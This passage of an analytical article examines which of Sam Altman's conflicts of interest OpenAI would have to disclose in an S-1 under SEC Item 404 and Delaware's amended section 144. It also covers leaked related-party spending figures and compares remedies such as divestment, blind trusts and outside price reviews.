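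The Reddit deal best shows the weakness of the exclusion. OpenAI could probably omit the deal, even though Altman took part in the negotiations for OpenAI while his Reddit holdings were worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Altman's stake in Reddit is below the 10% limit, but the exclusion still might not apply, because the limit covers the combined holdings of all OpenAI's related persons. OpenAI would have to add Altman's shares to those of its other directors, executives and large shareholders, and their families. If these people and companies together owned another 1.3% of Reddit when the deal was signed, the exclusion would not apply. The same could happen with Stripe if a large OpenAI shareholder also owned a lot of it. The known Cerebras holders at OpenAI are very unlikely to reach the limit, since Greg Brockman's stake is about as small as Altman's.

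The Helion agreements probably meet the $120,000 threshold, even though OpenAI had not bought any power by the time of the Musk trial. OpenAI's lawyers might argue that the deals did not yet involve that much money, but the rule covers arrangements and proposed deals as well as completed purchases, and it counts optional payments in a deal with instalments. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, 5 gigawatts of electricity would cost $250,000 an hour, so OpenAI would pass the threshold in less than 30 minutes.

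### What OpenAI could leave out

The S-1 would probably omit OpenAI's refusal to invest $500 million in Helion, because the rule covers only deals that happened or are "currently proposed", and a rejected proposal is neither. It would omit Altman's talks with Stoke Space for the same reason, unless OpenAI and Stoke were still pursuing a deal.

The rule applies even less to Altman's reported request that SoftBank invest in Helion, because OpenAI was not a party to that investment. If SoftBank owns more than 5% of OpenAI, the S-1 would have to describe SoftBank's investment in OpenAI, but not necessarily what Altman asked of SoftBank at the time.

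These gaps matter because the rejected proposals contain some of the best evidence about Altman's conduct. A company's related-person section could be empty even if its chief executive had repeatedly asked it to invest in his own startups, as long as it refused every time. The ten attorneys general went beyond what that section would show and requested information on every transaction Altman had sought. They also warned that failing to disclose conflicts would expose OpenAI to investigation under securities law, Bloomberg Law reported.

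OpenAI could also omit a deal whose price came from competitive bids. This exception is reasonable because rival offers protect a buyer from overpaying, but it is less reassuring if the conflicted executive helped write the bidding requirements.

The S-1 would not list all of Altman's investments. Investors might not learn of his stake in a startup that has never dealt with OpenAI until the two companies had negotiated and signed an agreement.

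Item 404 sets only a minimum, though. Investors can sue over a registration statement that leaves out important facts, so OpenAI's lawyers may recommend saying more about Altman's interests, perhaps in the section on risks. When OpenAI bought Software Applications, before any listing, it disclosed that a fund associated with Altman held a stake in the company.

### The duty to describe the conflict policy

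Another part of Item 404 would require OpenAI to publish its first official description of how it reviews such deals. The company would have to explain which transactions its policy covers, what standards it uses, who applies them and whether the policy is in writing. It would also have to identify any reported deal that was not reviewed or for which it did not follow its policy.

That last requirement could reveal a lot about Helion. If the policy required independent review before Altman recommended a supplier, and he recommended Helion before that review, OpenAI might have to admit a breach. If it required review only before the final vote, the description could show that Altman followed a weak rule. But companies often describe these policies in a few general paragraphs, and OpenAI would not have to publish the policy itself.

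OpenAI may not even have to describe its policies for reviewing related-person deals. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed treating every newly listed company, whatever its size, as a "non-accelerated filer" for at least five years. Under the proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), such companies could omit that description but would still have to report the deals. They would also not need an outside auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls during those years.

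The SEC argued that lighter requirements would encourage more companies to go public, which would give investors more information than they get about private companies. It also estimated that non-accelerated filers would make up only about 6.5% of the market by the value of shares that outsiders hold. The SEC's argument is good for small companies but poor for one as large as OpenAI. The SEC itself asked whether the very largest new companies needed the full five years.

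Comments were due by 20 July, and the SEC had not proposed an effective date, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings*. The rule was still a proposal in September, when GableGotwals' *A Summary of the SECs Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (2026) appeared. OpenAI has delayed its listing, which gives the SEC more time to finish the rule before the S-1 becomes public. There is no evidence that this was a reason for the delay.

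Other possible changes matter less. As of June 2026, the text of Item 404 had not changed since 2022. In November the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) listed Item 404 among the rules it would amend, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that existing requirements remain in force. If the SEC adopted the changes in 2027, most companies could first use them in 2028. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, has suggested raising the $120,000 threshold, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. That would hardly affect OpenAI, because most of its disputed deals are far larger.

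### What has leaked about related-party spending

OpenAI's June filing is still confidential, so the public can't yet read these disclosures. OpenAI must publish the registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The SEC usually releases its staff's comments and the company's replies at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so people who bought shares on the first day would not have seen what the staff had asked about Altman.

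Until then, the public has to rely on leaks. In June The Information reported OpenAI's figures for the first quarter of 2026, including payments to related parties. About 72% of OpenAI's *cost of revenue*, mainly the cost of running its models for customers, went to related parties such as Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. Wallstreetcn put their share of OpenAI's total spending at 45%. Related parties also provided $758 million of OpenAI's revenue, 12 times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI paid for $488 million of computing with its own shares.

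Other leaked figures make it possible to estimate the amounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports revenue of $5.7 billion, a gross margin of 39% and an operating loss of $9.3 billion. The gross margin implies a cost of revenue of about $3.5 billion, and 72% of that is $2.5 billion. Revenue plus the operating loss gives total operating costs of $15 billion, and 45% of that would be almost $7 billion in three months.

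It is unclear whether these figures came from the S-1. Wallstreetcn attributed them to the confidential filing, while The Next Web wrote that The Information had reviewed OpenAI's financial statements. The cash figures published the week before came from documents OpenAI had shared with shareholders, and Reuters could not immediately verify them, according to *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (Dey, 2026).

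The figures also reveal very little about Altman. Accounting rules refer to a *related party*, which the SEC defines separately from the *related person* in Item 404, though the two overlap. Microsoft meets both definitions because it owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, not because of Altman's outside investments. Wallstreetcn nevertheless presented the payments under a headline calling OpenAI Altman's private cash machine.

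OpenAI's 2025 spending with Microsoft included $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion in cost of revenue, according to leaked accounts reported in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* puts the total at $17.2 billion, about half of OpenAI's costs. OpenAI also received $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft.

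Microsoft also has a conflict of interest, because it is both a shareholder in OpenAI and a supplier to it. If OpenAI overpaid Microsoft by $100 million, Microsoft would receive all of that money and bear about $27 million of the loss through its stake. Investors should want to know how OpenAI negotiates with Microsoft, but a contract that favored Microsoft would not make Altman richer.

Cape Fear Advisors described the related-party transactions in OpenAI's 2025 accounts as involving two large shareholders, and did not mention any company Altman backs. OpenAI may have paid those companies too little to report, or its accountants may not have classed them as related parties. The accounts are mild evidence that large sums were not flowing to companies Altman controlled. He could still have gained from agreements that raised a startup's valuation before OpenAI paid it anything.

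### What Delaware law allows

Delaware law determines whether a deal was proper, so even a complete S-1 would not settle that question. In March 2025, the state amended section 144 of its General Corporation Law to protect more deals in which a director or officer has an interest.

A court can no longer block such a deal or award damages because of that interest if a majority of the disinterested directors on the board or a committee approves it. Those directors must act in good faith and without gross negligence, and they must know the material facts, including any part the officer played in initiating, negotiating or approving the deal. A company can get the same protection through an informed vote of disinterested shareholders, or by showing that the deal was fair. The amendment also covers older deals, unless someone had gone to court over them by 17 February 2025.

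The old law gave judges more room to examine whether such a deal was fair, while the new law makes what the directors were told much more important. If they approved the 2024 Helion agreement knowing the size of Altman's stake and that he had proposed working with the company, a shareholder would find the agreement very hard to challenge. If they knew only that he owned some shares, OpenAI might have to prove it was fair.

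Altman's definition of recusal therefore does not settle the legal question. Staying out of the final vote helps, but the directors also need to know what he did beforehand.

A listing would make some shareholder lawsuits harder. Delaware courts presume that a director of a company listed on a national exchange is disinterested in a deal if the director is not a party to it and the board has found the director independent under the exchange's rules. A shareholder needs substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption. Adam D'Angelo's early investment in Cerebras might be such a fact if he still held a significant stake when OpenAI signed its contract with the company.

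Shareholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect board minutes and the papers directors received, which could show when Altman disclosed a stake. The 2025 amendment generally limits them to formal records like these. Emails and Slack messages, where Altman might first have suggested a supplier, are much harder to get.

### Comparing the remedies

Neither the SEC nor Delaware requires OpenAI to eliminate Altman's conflicts. The company and Altman could still do more voluntarily, and none of the main options depends on a listing.

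| Remedy | What it would help establish | Main cost | Does the postponed listing delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the conflict policy | What Altman had to tell the directors, and what recusal required | Almost nothing, apart from possible embarrassment | No; only the compulsory description waits |
| List all his holdings | What the directors know now, and which future deals need review | Loss of privacy for Altman and hundreds of startups | No; only the compulsory disclosures wait |
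| Sell the stakes | Nothing about past deals, but he would no longer gain from new ones | Tax, and a lower price for shares that are hard to sell | No |
| Put the stakes in a blind trust | Very little | Fees, and Altman's loss of control | No |
| Ban deals with his companies | Nothing about past deals, but recusal would matter less in future | OpenAI might lose a good supplier | No |
| Commission outside price reviews | Whether OpenAI overpaid, and so part of who gained | Fees, and some delay to each deal | No |

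Publishing the policy is the easiest first step. It would show whether Altman's account of a "standard corporate recusal" matches OpenAI's rules, and whether those rules cover early talks and investments by his husband. The public would still need dated records to judge whether Altman followed the rules.

A full list of holdings would be more intrusive. Many startups do not want competitors to know who owns them, and Altman has a reasonable claim to some privacy about companies that OpenAI will never deal with. OpenAI could avoid most of this intrusion by giving the complete list to the independent directors and publishing only his stakes in companies that it deals with or is seriously considering dealing with. To avoid repeating the Reddit problem, the list would need regular updates and dollar values as well as percentages.

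Selling would remove the incentive, which disclosure cannot do, but it would be expensive for Altman. If a buyer demanded a 20% discount on a Helion stake worth $4.6 billion, he would give up about $920 million before tax. A sale that large might also alarm Helion's other investors. Selling only part of the stake could leave the public worse off. If Altman cut his stake from 30% to 9.9%, he would still have about $1.5 billion in Helion, but OpenAI could probably stop reporting its deals with the company.

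A blind trust would be cheaper, but it would hardly help with Altman's stake in Helion. Blind trusts work best for shares that trade every day, such as those in Cerebras, where his conflict is already small.

A complete ban on deals with Altman's companies would be too broad. OpenAI might have to replace Stripe, for example, though Altman owns less than 1% of it. A ban limited to companies in which he has a very large stake would be much more sensible. Barring deals with Helion would have little effect on OpenAI in the near future, because Helion is still years from running a plant at full power. OpenAI could seek similar options from other fusion companies in the meantime.

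Of the remedies in the table, only an outside price review could show whether OpenAI got a fair price in a past deal. A reviewer could compare the Reddit contract with Reddit's other licences, or the Cerebras contract with offers from rival chipmakers. A review that cost $1 million would be 0.2% of the $500 million that Altman wanted OpenAI to invest in Helion. The independent directors should choose the reviewer, because a firm that Altman's staff hired would have a reason to please him.

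A price review would be less reliable for Helion, since nobody sells fusion power yet. The reviewer would also need to ask whether OpenAI had any use for the agreement and what Helion gained by showing it to investors. Until Altman sells most of his stake, a ban on new Helion deals would protect OpenAI better than another review. The directors could impose the ban and commission a review of the existing agreements now.
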